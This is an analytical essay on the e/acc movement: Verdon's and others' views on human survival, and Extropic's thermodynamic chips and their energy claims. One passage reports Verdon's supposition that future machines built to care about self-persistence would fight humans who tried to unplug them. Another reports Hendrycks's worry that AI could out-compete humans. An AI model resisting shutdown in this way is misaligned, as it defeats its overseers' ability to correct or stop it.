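Whether Andreessen's conclusion follows depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could save 5 per cent of them, so that delaying it by a year meant 3 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so if developers used the extra year to lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the delay would save 8 million lives on average. On these assumptions, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by just under 0.04 percentage points. Someone who shared Andreessen's concern for human life, but thought a year of safety research would lower the risk by more than that, should want the delay.

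Andreessen had already written in a June 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error", because a machine is not alive and does not want anything. He thus disagrees with people who fear extinction mostly about facts, since both he and they would regard extinction as a disaster.

### What Verdon told Fridman

Verdon spoke to Fridman in December 2023, within weeks of the Forbes article. Fridman began their discussion of AI's dangers with four recommendations from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers. The researchers wanted independent auditors to have access to AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, companies to adopt safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities, and the law to make companies liable for foreseeable harm. Verdon agreed about liability. He called the one-third share "very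 arbitrary", expected auditing firms to "naturally pop up" because customers would want proof of quality, and did not address the compulsory safety measures. He argued more generally that customers who are liable for what an AI system does will not buy an unreliable one, so the market will select for systems that do what people want.

This is a human-benefit argument, and it is reasonable for ordinary products but weakest for the danger Fridman had in mind. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Even if people survived, a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

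Fridman then asked whether Verdon was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon did not say either way. "We may dilute ourselves," he said, since many workers might be AI systems, but people who augmented themselves would become much more prosperous. He expected these people to coexist with AI that has no biological component. This is the merger view, which he offered as a forecast rather than a condition of his support.

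A few sentences later he said that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If so, coexistence depends on humans contributing something to growth. Fridman raised an argument from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who agrees that AI develops by a kind of evolution but thinks natural selection will favour AIs over humans and may lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that people run the AI systems that are useful to them, which puts the systems under the kind of selection that turned wolves into dogs. He thought humans together with AI were a powerful combination, and said, "it's not clear to me that pure AI would select out that combination."

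The comparison with dogs holds as long as people decide which systems run. Humans could breed wolves into dogs because they controlled the animals' food and breeding, and Hendrycks worries that people will lose that kind of control. Verdon's last remark is also more modest than the rest of the interview. He said only that he saw no clear reason why AI would drop humans, and did not claim to know that it would keep them.

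Verdon declined to give his p(doom), the probability that AI kills all or most humans, and called it "a very sloppy calculation". He said a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, but people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution rewarded those who did. He also argued that nobody can predict far ahead in a chaotic system, because a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. He asks people who expect doom to set out the chain of events that would lead to it, with a probability for each step, and says he usually finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely.

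Verdon's point about bias is fair, but his argument from chaos would also rule out predictions that people can make reliably. We can predict that July in Montreal will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather there on a particular day next year. The chance of human extinction is a broad question like the one about July and January. Verdon didn't follow his own argument either. Earlier in the interview, he had said that, according to physics, the future was "going to be better and grander statistically". He also said that AI in the hands of a few companies and a government was one of the biggest existential risks and had "a much higher likelihood" than scenarios out of science fiction, a comparison that requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

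He fears that concentrated power would harm people. "When you centralize power too much, humans do horrible things," he said, and he called the result "the darkest timeline". He also described acceleration as a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. But he wanted e/acc to value life and consciousness in a way "not just centered on humanity", which is a gentler version of the indifference expressed in the *Notes*.

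When Fridman asked in this interview whether mortality was a feature or a bug, Verdon replied, "I am for death." He was talking about turnover, though the remark would look like hostility if quoted alone. He saw a problem in a king who never died or a company that kept its monopoly for ever. "Everything must die at some point," he said, naming companies, empires and people, but not species. He went on to say that people should live longer because they need more time to learn.

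### Interviews and a debate in 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reports in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that Verdon had previously backed out of a debate with Hendrycks and refused one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2024, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and expects uncontrolled AI to end very badly. They argued largely about markets, regulation and who should have power over technology. Verdon took the same position on these subjects as he had with Fridman. To the extent that it concerns survival at all, that position belongs with the human-benefit view.

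Other hosts invited Guillaume Verdon to explain the movement under his own name. On the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he discussed human happiness, "Domesticating AI" and "AI Humans vs. Humans". The investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc as compatible with religion in his episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. If the two are compatible, an adherent doesn't have to be indifferent to humans, since Christianity, for example, gives humans a special standing among living things.

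In December 2024 Reason introduced its interview with Verdon by quoting a post from the Jezos account. The post addresses people who claim to be building "an artificial god in the human image" and continues, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Read literally, this describes humans as one product of a larger process and adherents as servants of that process, which suggests some indifference to human survival. But the post doesn't mention whether people will survive, and Verdon had told Fridman that he called thermodynamics a god partly for fun.

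The magazine also spent about five minutes of the conversation on the question "Will AI make humans irrelevant?" Irrelevance is different from extinction, because people could live long and comfortable lives in a world that machines ran. An adherent might accept that outcome without accepting that people should die.

### The Manifold interview of July 2026

Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* is an interview with Verdon that Steve Hsu and two colleagues recorded for the documentary film *Machine God*. Hsu asked Verdon to imagine an objector who accepts that evolution tends towards greater intelligence but is "wedded to this ape body". The objector doesn't care that something much better may come along, and says, "If humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that."

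Verdon told Manifold that he understood the feeling. Creatures that did not want their genes to continue left no descendants, he said, so everyone alive has inherited the wish. He then asked listeners to look at all the competing groups from the outside. He said they are all made of the same rare and precious kind of matter, so he saw a need for a "substrate-agnostic" morality, one that does not depend on what a mind is made of.

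This is indifference again, and the evolutionary explanation does little to support it. The objector can accept that explanation of his preference and still keep the preference. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and hardly anyone thinks worse of parental love for that reason.

Verdon expected life to take several paths. People who stay biological and static will "progressively become low fitness and die out". Some may remain biological but change their genes quickly, perhaps with help from AI. Others will merge with machines through wearable devices or implants, and some minds will be purely synthetic, with no connection to humans. He said he was "at peace with all these paths happening".

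Hsu replied that the doomers would veto any future in which "the little ape-like thing" was gone. Verdon answered that genes would keep drifting even if people shut down every machine, and he asked what it would mean to preserve what exists now. This is a good point over hundreds of thousands of years, because no species stays the same. But under genetic drift parents raise children who closely resemble them, and nobody has to die early for the species to change, whereas the people Hsu was speaking for fear something that could happen to their own families.

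The same conversation contains plenty of evidence for the other two attitudes. Verdon wanted to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither people nor machines live as parasites on the other. Hsu suggested that future machines might have brains very unlike those of apes, and Verdon agreed but added that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He said he would "absolutely" upload his mind to a computer, though he did not need to live forever. He expected AI to lengthen lives and help people deflect asteroids. He also thought that spreading AI widely would save many lives by preventing wars between a few very powerful systems.

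He also raised a subject that he had not discussed with Fridman. He said that people talk a great deal about aligning machines with human wishes, and that he was also interested in aligning human culture with the "persistence of machines", partly for human safety. He thought that present systems had "little to no interest in self-persistence", but that developers could build ones that did. If a group of humans then threatened to unplug them and bomb the data centres, the machines would have a reason to fight. This is a sensible argument against provoking such machines, but it applies equally to building them.

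When asked about his proudest achievement, he said that his work was meant to give civilisation more intelligence, "which to me is the ultimate good". He seems to value intelligence above longer lives and a peaceful merger, though he expects and would welcome both.

One passage fits this ranking badly. Verdon described a future in which a world government used a single AI to control everyone, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." He argued that such a government would stifle progress, but he also said that it was "no way to live", which is a judgement about the lives of the people under it. So he seems to care about human freedom for its own sake, regardless of his theory.

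### Has an adherent called extinction acceptable?

In the *Notes* and in his conversations with Fridman and Hsu, Verdon never says that human extinction would be acceptable. His remark about being "at peace" comes closest. He was answering a question about humans going away, and one of the paths on his list ends with unmodified humans dying out. But the list also includes people who change their genes and people who merge with machines, and he expected those paths to be taken at the same time. In that interview, he accepted that humans who refuse to change would gradually disappear, but not that everyone of human descent would. A parent who wants ordinary human grandchildren may still find this bad enough.

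Mowshowitz, a critic, wrote that Jezos supports things that Jezos himself thinks are likely to kill all humans, "with him outright saying he is fine with that". He relied on posts from the Jezos account, and one reader replied that the tweet in question implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction". Mowshowitz also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, thinks he and Jezos do not seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes. On this reading, they expect the same future, which Yudkowsky calls terrible and Jezos calls good.

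This is hard to accept given what Verdon said in the Fridman interview, which came out later that month. He said that the most likely future was one of augmented humans, that the market would produce AI that served people, and that paths to doom usually contained an impossible step. He may be wrong, but he does not share Yudkowsky's forecast. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's article said a friend had described e/acc as an "alignment by default" philosophy, whose adherents think markets will not produce AI that kills everyone, because so much value would be lost.

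The same friend said that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc adherents would think it good that AI survived, because some conscious life is better than none. Many people who love humanity could agree with that. Critics often infer from it that humans should give way so that AI can flourish, which is a much stronger claim.

Mother Jones made a milder charge when it described e/acc as "outcome neutral", meaning that its supporters will say any future that technology companies bring about is the right one. This is wrong about Andreessen, who names the outcomes he wants. It is closer to the truth about Verdon, who is at peace with every path except tyranny.

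Some less prominent adherents seem to have accepted extinction. Mowshowitz wrote that in surveys "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Jezos. The figure is his rough estimate, and people who answer questions on Twitter are sometimes joking. Still, it suggests that some people in the movement hold the view and that most who use the label reject it.

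### Before and after Forbes named him

Verdon could be expected to soften his message after December 2023, when he began to speak publicly as the head of a company with investors. He also told Fridman that when he wrote as Jezos he made his own thoughts "a bit more extreme", and in the Manifold interview he described Jezos as an "instrumental character" he had created to pull opinion away from the doomers. The Fridman interview does sound softer than the *Notes*, with more about prosperity and less about leaving the human form behind.

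The rest of the record does not fit that explanation well. The four goals with their talk of human flourishing date from before Forbes named him, so the gentler message was already available. He told Greer that he wrote the *Notes* in what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before Extropic took over his life, which means that he already had a company to think about. And in 2026, with investors and employees and his real name attached, he was as blunt about humans who do not adapt as he had ever been under the pseudonym. (Extropic's funding announcement, as quoted by Turing Church, does use the movement's vocabulary more tamely. It promises "the ultimate substrate for generative AI", where the substrate is a product.)

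The difference between Verdon's answers is better explained by the questions he was asked than by the size or type of the audience, since Hsu's film and Fridman's podcast are both meant for non-specialists. Fridman asked whether Verdon feared that AI would replace humans, and Verdon told him what he thought would happen. Hsu asked why anyone should accept a world without humans, so Verdon had to say what he thought was valuable. The two answers are consistent, and he more or less gave both in the Manifold interview.

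He has changed his mind about regulation without changing his view of human survival. In 2023 he wanted "separation of AI and state". By 2026 he thought that some balance between central and local control was right in principle and that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", although he still preferred none for now.

### What each attitude predicts

When Fridman asked Verdon about Elon Musk, who warns about AI and also builds it, he suggested a way to check what people believe: "Look at the actions, not just the words." Verdon pointed to Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, as a sign that Musk was preparing to merge with AI if he could not stop it.

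The table applies that advice to the four attitudes, listing what a sincere holder of each would do if nothing else, such as the hope of profit, influenced the choice. Some activities are weak evidence of a person's attitude. Someone indifferent to human survival might build a faster AI chip, but so might someone who expected a merger or hoped to cure cancer. Spending on protecting people is stronger evidence, especially where it slows the growth of AI, because a believer in human benefit has a reason to pay for it that an indifferent person lacks.

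| Attitude | Would build | Would fund | Would oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Weapons, or AI intended to harm people | Campaigns for fewer humans or none | Medicine, safety research and other protection for people |
| Indifference | Whatever adds most to total intelligence and energy use, with or without people | The cheapest route to more computing power, with nothing set aside for human safety | Any rule that slows AI, even one that clearly protects people |
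| Merger view | Brain implants, wearable devices, genetic enhancement and mind uploading | Neurotechnology, biotechnology and AI that individuals can own | Bans on human enhancement, and AI that only a few can use |
| Human-benefit view | Medicines, cheap energy and AI tools that people find useful | Health research, and AI safety where it is likely to save lives | Rules that cost more lives than they save, and AI products that do the same |

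## What Extropic builds

Verdon told Fridman to judge people by their actions, and most of his own work since 2022 has gone into Extropic. The company designs chips it calls thermodynamic sampling units (TSUs). Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that a user gives a TSU numbers that define a probability distribution, and the chip returns samples from it. A sample is one random outcome, like one roll of a die, but a TSU's outcome can be a pattern of thousands of ones and zeros. The user decides which patterns are likely.

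Generative AI depends on sampling. A chatbot gives a probability to each word that could come next and usually picks one at random, and many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture step by step. Today's chips produce randomness with arithmetic, and they use enough energy on each bit to keep the natural jitter of electrons from flipping it. Extropic's engineers want to use that jitter as their source of randomness. In Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*, Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who works on similar machines, compared ordinary computing to an ocean liner that uses a lot of energy to plough through the waves, and thermodynamic computing to surfing.

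In December 2023, Extropic announced a $14.1 million seed round, its first large funding. It has since signed a letter of intent for up to $75 million from the US Department of Commerce (Extropic, 2026).

### From one pbit to a network

The basic part is the probabilistic bit, or pbit. An ordinary bit stays at 0 or 1 until the computer changes it. A pbit's output voltage jumps at random between a low level, which stands for 0, and a high level, which stands for 1. A control voltage sets how often the output is high. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) compares the circuit to a weighted coin and puts its speed at millions to hundreds of millions of flips a second.

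*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test of one of these circuits. The chance of reading a 1 followed an S-shaped curve as the control voltage changed. The circuit took about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to lose most of its memory of its previous state, so readings must be at least that far apart to give nearly independent flips.

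In a network, the neighbours of a pbit help to set its control voltage. It is convenient to write +1 for a pbit that reads 1 and −1 for a pbit that reads 0. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, give the rule for Extropic's newest chip, Z1:

P(pbit i reads 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(h_i + Σ J_ij s_j)])

Here s_j is the state of neighbour j, and Σ sums over all the neighbours. The coupling J_ij is the strength of the link between two pbits. A positive coupling makes them tend to agree, and a negative one makes them tend to differ. The bias h_i is the pbit's own leaning. If the bias and the neighbours' influence add up to 0, the chance of a 1 is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent for a total of 0.5, 88 per cent for a total of 1 and 98 per cent for a total of 2.

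Physicists call such a network an Ising model, after a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Every pattern of ones and zeros has an energy:

E = −Σ h_i s_i − Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The second sum counts each linked pair once. The probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−E), so low-energy patterns are common and high-energy patterns are rare. This energy is a score that the user programs and is separate from the electricity the chip consumes.

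To see how this works with two pbits, suppose A has a bias of 0.5, B has no bias, and the coupling between them is 0.5.

| A | B | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.72 | 53.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 19.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 7.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 19.7% |

The last column is each weight divided by the sum of the weights, 5.09. B has no bias of its own, but it is 1 about 61 per cent of the time because A is usually 1 and B tends to match A.

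### Gibbs sampling

Nobody can make a table like this for a large network, since 300 pbits have more patterns than the observable universe has atoms. Gibbs sampling avoids the table by updating the pbits in turn, each according to the current state of its neighbours.

Suppose A and B both start at 0. The chip updates A first. A's bias contributes 0.5 and its link to B contributes −0.5, so the total is 0 and A becomes 1 with a probability of 50 per cent. If it does, B's total is 0.5 when the chip updates it next, so B becomes 1 with a probability of 73 per cent. These two updates make up one iteration. Over many runs from the same start, both pbits would be 1 in 37 per cent of runs after one iteration, 50 per cent after two and 53 per cent after three. The correct figure is 53.4 per cent, so this small network needs only a few iterations before its starting values have little effect. A larger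 network with stronger links can need thousands, and engineers call this number the network's mixing time.

Updating a quarter of a million pbits one by one would be slow, but updating linked pbits at the same time would give wrong results, because each would respond to a state that the other was just leaving. Extropic solves this with chromatic Gibbs sampling, which colours the network like a chessboard. On Z1, each pbit is linked to its four nearest neighbours, four pbits a knight's move away, and eight pbits reached by one of two longer L-shaped jumps. Every link joins a black square to a white one, so the chip can update all the black pbits together while the white ones stay fixed, and then update all the white ones.

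To make the network useful, a programmer must find biases and couplings that make the desired patterns likely. One standard method is to hold some pbits at values taken from real examples, measure how often linked pairs agree, and compare that with the rate when the network runs freely. The programmer then adjusts each coupling to shrink the difference, and repeats.

Amico and colleagues estimate that one iteration of the whole Z1 chip will use about 0.3 nanojoules. Reading out the result uses as much energy as 100 to 1,000 iterations, and loading new couplings uses considerably more, so they recommend loading them no more than about once a second. The chip is therefore suited to drawing many samples from one distribution. Running a model too large to fit on the available chips would require repeatedly loading new couplings, which would remove much of the benefit.

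### Test chips and software

*Thermodynamic Hardware* dates Extropic's first chip, X0, to early 2025. Earlier researchers had mostly built pbits with exotic components, such as tiny magnetic devices, that are hard to combine with ordinary transistors in a factory. Extropic built X0 to test whether transistors alone would work. The chip contains pbits, as well as circuits that act like loaded dice with several faces and circuits whose output follows a bell curve. Extropic reported that its models of the noise were largely correct and that the circuits worked.

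Extropic unveiled X0 in October 2025 together with XTR-0, a desktop machine that connects boards carrying X0 chips to an ordinary processor and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip that users can rewire. The company said at the time that X0 was too small for the machine to be commercially useful. By the summer of 2026 it had shipped dozens of the machines to early adopters and built a small cluster of them for remote use, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026).

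Extropic's software lets people write programs for chips they cannot yet buy. THRML, which is open source, simulates networks of pbits on graphics processors (GPUs). Torx, released in 2026, is a more general tool for building programs out of random steps. Extropic has run some Torx programs on XTR-0.

A third tool, Thermalizers, is meant to translate Torx programs into networks for Z1. A program has inputs and outputs, but an Ising model has only pbits linked to their neighbours, so Amico and colleagues hold one group of pbits at the input values, let the rest settle, and read the output from some of those. They adjust the couplings until the output has nearly the right probabilities. By their measure, the error of the whole program is the sum of the errors of its steps, so a program of 100 steps can be 100 times as inaccurate as one step. The error can stop growing when the effects of earlier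 steps fade. They tried the method only in software, on a random walk, a simple model of births and deaths, and a simulated stock market trained on past prices.

### Z1

Z1 is the first chip that Extropic has designed to do substantial work. It has 269,568 pbits in eight cores, measures less than twelve millimetres on each side, and is supposed to take samples more than 50 million times a second while using less than one watt. Extropic announced in the summer of 2026 that it had taped out the chip, meaning it had finished the design and sent it for manufacture, so these figures describe what a finished Z1 should do. Extropic's home page, *Thermodynamic Computing*, lists only XTR-0 under hardware.

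The launch announcement gives Z1 215,904 coupling parameters, which cannot be right if each pbit has 16 neighbours. Because each link joins two pbits, 269,568 pbits would have about 2.16 million links. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a research post from September, gives 2,135,904. That is about 1 per cent lower, as expected if pbits at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours. The announcement's figure is probably a misprint with a missing 3, though the September post repeats it in a caption.

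Z1's speed is less certain. Amico and colleagues expect between 1 million and 10 million iterations a second. A 50 MHz clock would allow up to 25 million, since each iteration needs two updates. The pbit that Jelinčič and colleagues measured would allow about 5 million, if the chip waited 100 nanoseconds for each colour. To make full use of its clock, Z1 will need pbits several times faster. This is plausible, because Jelinčič and colleagues believe a better design could be much faster, and Extropic reports higher speeds for some of its circuits.

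Extropic plans to offer early access to three products in 2027: a stick with two Z1 chips for small devices, a card with 16 chips for workstations and servers, and a cluster of a billion pbits built from the cards. A billion pbits requires about 3,710 chips, or 232 cards. At under one watt each, the chips would use less than 3.7 kilowatts, although the FPGAs and other electronics on the cards would add to that. This is a modest number of chips by industry standards, but Extropic has so far shipped dozens of test machines and would have to manufacture, test and connect thousands of new chips by the end of 2027.

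### The 10,000-fold energy claim

Extropic often says that its technology can use 10,000 times less energy, but it uses that figure for different comparisons. In *Inside X0 and XTR-0*, the company compared one flip of a pbit with one addition on an ordinary processor. An AI system needs many flips and many additions, so that ratio does not show how much energy a whole task would save. Jelinčič and colleagues made the claim that matters more for AI, comparing the energy needed to generate a picture. All seven declared that they were part of Extropic, which hopes to sell the technology. Verdon was one of them, although he is credited only with suggestions at the idea stage.

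Their task was to generate pictures like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small images of clothes and shoes, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones.

Earlier designers tried to make a single network represent a whole collection of images, which hinders mixing, the sampler's movement between different kinds of image. A good model of aeroplanes and dogs gives low energy to both and high energy to the nonsensical images in between. Gibbs sampling changes an image a little at a time, so it has to pass through those high-energy images to get from a dog to an aeroplane. A climb of 10 units of energy has a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000. The better the model separates dogs from aeroplanes, the longer the chip takes to draw independent samples.

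Jelinčič and colleagues divided the work among a chain of up to eight networks. The first receives random dots, and each removes some of the noise and passes the result to the next. Each network's output has to stay close to its input, so the sampling rarely has to cross a high barrier. The diffusion models behind many image generators use the same idea, but here pbits do the sampling at each step.

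The energy estimate multiplies eight networks by 250 iterations each, a grid of 4,900 pbits, and about 2 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per pbit per iteration, which gives roughly 20 nanojoules per picture. The paper compares this with several kinds of image generator running on a GPU and reports that they use about 10,000 times as much energy for similar quality.

Only a small part of the calculation, the pbit's response curve and speed, comes from measurements on silicon. The team took the pbit's energy use from simulations based on the manufacturer's data, and used physical models to estimate the energy needed to set the biases, distribute the clock signal and communicate between pbits. They trained and ran the networks on a simulator. When a version of the paper appeared in npj Unconventional Computing, The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture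 That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* described the wider computer as theoretical.

The figure of 2 femtojoules may be too low for Z1. Amico and colleagues' estimate for the whole chip works out at about 1.2 femtojoules per pbit, but *Z1T*, which Extropic published three weeks later, assumes 13. The two figures may cover different parts of the circuit. If 13 is the right figure to use, the energy saving on the clothing pictures is still about 1,500-fold, down from 10,000-fold.

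Jelinčič and colleagues favoured the GPU by assuming that it ran at its manufacturer's advertised efficiency, which real programs seldom reach. But a GPU is general-purpose, and a digital chip designed only to make small black-and-white pictures would also use much less energy. They did not include such a chip in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from pbits and how much from specialisation.

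The simplicity of the task is a more serious limitation. When the researchers moved to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they needed a conventional neural network to translate between the photographs and the pbits. This hybrid matched a purely conventional generator while using a neural network about a tenth of the size, and they estimated the total energy saving at roughly a factor of ten. That would be valuable to anyone who runs a data centre, but it is a thousandth of the figure in Extropic's publicity. The CIFAR-10 images are also only one step up in difficulty, and far simpler than those that commercial systems produce. The researchers called the hybrid a naive first attempt and expect better hybrids to do more.

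They also found that adding pbits to the networks improved the pictures only if each pbit also had more neighbours, and otherwise could make them worse. Each pbit in Z1 has sixteen links, which are fixed in the silicon.

### Language models on Z1

Most of the energy in commercial AI goes into transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Transformers rely on large multiplications in which every input affects every output. Z1 can't do these directly because each pbit is linked to only 16 others. In September 2026 Extropic presented Z1T, a small transformer-like language model in which each output depends on only four inputs. Four pbits represent each input, which uses all 16 links. The chip draws 32 samples of each output and averages them. An FPGA does the work that doesn't suit pbits.

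Extropic estimates that Z1T would use about 295 nanojoules for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 40,900 on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Its claim of a more than 100-fold energy saving is based on this comparison, which assumes that the H100 achieves 10 per cent of its theoretical performance. At 50 per cent the saving falls to 28-fold, and at 100 per cent to 14-fold. Extropic notes that training runs for large models such as Llama 3 reach around 40 per cent and argues that very sparse models reach much less.

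Several other assumptions favour Z1T. The H100 has to run the model as though every output depended on all 512 possible inputs, so more than 99 per cent of its multiplications in those layers are by zero. An H100 owner would probably run a smaller conventional model of the same quality instead. The estimate also leaves out the energy used to move data between Z1 and the FPGA, and it assumes as many Z1 chips as the model needs without giving the number.

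The largest omission is the last step, in which the system calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the FPGA does this, Extropic's estimate rises from 295 nanojoules to about 136,400, more than three times the H100's figure, which excludes that step. The H100 would also need extra energy for it, so Z1T might still use less. The comparison would depend on the energy used by the digital part of the system rather than by the pbits.

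The same is true even without the last step. Of the 295 nanojoules, the FPGA uses 286 and the pbits use 9, so pbits that used no energy would save only another 3 per cent. Similarly, *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026), from another group, projects that its network of 4,096 Ising spins would use 0.11 microjoules per image, but the complete system needs at least 5.9, mostly for the digital decoder that turns the spins into a picture.

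MindStudio, a software vendor, made some of these criticisms in its account of Z1T. It noted that the sparse models need about ten times as much computation to match the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that the helper chip, an FPGA, uses most of the energy. It added that nobody can generate text with the released model on the intended hardware, because Z1 is not available. Extropic had acknowledged much of this in its own post, which called the work an initial study and said that the company had designed Z1 before considering transformers. Extropic says a future chip could take over more of the FPGA's work and reach a saving of up to 1,000-fold. That is possible, but the operations it left to the FPGA are the ones that Z1 does badly or not at all.

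### Normal Computing

Normal Computing, a New York company, also makes thermodynamic chips but has not linked them to e/acc's doctrine. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds risky research, supports the company.

Extropic's hardware is a network of circuits joined by other circuits whose strength the user can program. According to Live Science, the voltages settle into equilibrium after a disturbance, then keep fluctuating because of noise. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) distinguishes this approach, in which voltages vary continuously, from hardware based on pbits. The design it describes samples from bell curves and does linear algebra.

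Noise in a circuit can help with arithmetic. Suppose the circuit's energy is 2x² − 2x, where x is the voltage in suitable units and the energy is in units of kT, the thermal energy used in the discussion of Crooks above. The energy is lowest at x = 0.5, so the voltage fluctuates around 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. In general, an energy of ½ax² − bx gives an average voltage of b/a and a variance of 1/a. Recording the voltage for long enough and taking the average therefore divides b by a without a processor doing the division. With many coupled circuits, a becomes a table of numbers, and the average voltages give the solution to a set of simultaneous equations.

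Extropic and Normal Computing chose different circuits and problems to begin with, though their choices overlap. Extropic's X0 has circuits that sample from bell curves, and *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* suggests that small changes to Normal's design could make it suitable for diffusion models. Both companies use physical noise to draw samples that a digital computer would have to calculate. An engineer can have good reasons to build such a machine without believing that the universe favours intelligence, so Verdon's decision to build one is weak evidence that his doctrine shaped it.

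### Whether the design reflects indifference to humans

Extropic's chips rely on different thermodynamics from the doctrine. A TSU uses a rule physicists have known since the nineteenth century, that low-energy patterns are more probable in a system at equilibrium. The *Notes* rely on claims about systems far from equilibrium and about the direction of history. Extropic's engineers need the physics of noisy, driven circuits to understand their transistors, but the chip would work equally well if the *Notes* were wrong about everything else. The chip also isn't close to any fundamental limit of physics, since one pbit update dissipates 2 femtojoules, or about half a million kT.

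The product even seems to conflict with the doctrine on one point. Jezos and bayeslord called it "more optimal" to turn free energy into entropy faster, while Extropic promises customers that they will dissipate less. Verdon could answer that samples that take less energy will let people run far more AI on the same electricity. Extropic expresses this idea in its statement on the federal funding, where it measures a nation's strength by the watts the nation generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. On this measure, efficiency serves the growth of intelligence, the goal stated in the *Notes*, though a chip company with no philosophy would also want its customers to buy more computing.

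A TSU draws samples from the distribution its user has programmed. It has no goals of its own, and none of the products Extropic describes is an autonomous agent, though other people could put the chips into one. Extropic promotes them for robots, autonomous systems and defence, where machines have to make decisions under uncertainty on little power. It also invites developers to let their AI agents run experiments on its simulator. A sampling chip in a military drone or an ambulance might help estimate where an object is, but the people who designed and deployed the vehicle would decide what it did with the estimate.

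The uses Extropic mentions fit several attitudes to human survival. The company hopes the two-chip stick will power augmented-reality glasses, which would suit someone who expects people to merge with their devices. It has also published work on drug discovery, which would suit someone who believes the technology will benefit people. Large clusters for AI research could appeal to either person, or to someone indifferent to humans. None of these uses is a reason to infer hostility toward humans.

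Extropic's launch plan includes software, chips, cards and a cluster, but no work on making the AI that runs on them safe for people. This omission is the closest thing to evidence of indifference to human survival. A founder who gave human survival no special weight would probably leave out such work, but so would most young chip companies, which usually leave the safety of AI models to the people who train them.

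## What other adherents build and fund

Verdon is the only e/acc founder whose company anyone can examine in detail. There is much less evidence about the other three founding accounts, and the movement's richest supporters mostly fund other people's work. Investing in a company is weaker evidence of belief than founding one, because an investor hopes to profit and leaves the daily decisions to others.

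### The other founding accounts

Jayden, who posts as @creatine_cycle, now hosts Atlas Media Labs' satirical podcast *Members of Technical Staff*, named after a job title that AI laboratories give their engineers. Its stated aim is to chronicle the "culture, scandal, and humourlessness" of San Francisco. It started in 2025 and has run for 40 episodes, including ones on OpenAI's purchase of the technology talk show TBPN, AI start-ups, the city's social habits and the risks of injecting peptides. Its sponsors include AI companies that train custom language models and apply AI edits to code.

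Jayden discussed e/acc again in *The Rise of the Anonymous Tech Twitter Account, with Spor*, an episode of the podcast Members of Technical Staff. The episode covers e/acc's quarrel with effective altruism and a joke from anonymous Twitter that divides people into "wordcels", who are good with words, and "shape rotators", who are good at spatial problems. Jayden's link to e/acc is as firm as Verdon's, since both launched it, but a comedy podcast is poor evidence of Jayden's views on human survival.

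bayeslord's link is equally firm. Besides signing the *Notes* and debating AI safety on Moment of Zen, he discussed the movement's foundations and future with the writer Nadia Asparouhova on Upstream, a podcast hosted by Erik Torenberg. His public work under that name consists of writing and conversation. @zestular's consists of even less, a share in the launch and apparently the movement's name. Neither has publicly attached the pseudonym to a company or an AI system. Either of them could work at an AI laboratory or have nothing to do with AI, and outsiders have no way to tell.

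### Andreessen Horowitz

The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had both signalled support by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. Andreessen's link is stronger because he also joined the founders' discussion and praised Jezos in his manifesto. But his venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has many partners and he doesn't choose every investment himself, so its portfolio is evidence of what he is willing to profit from and only indirect evidence of what he believes.

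In 2023 the firm backed Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and Hippocratic AI, which makes software that speaks to patients. At the end of that year it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of language models. In 2024 it helped fund Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had founded to build a safe AI system much more capable than people. None of these companies says its purpose is to replace humanity.

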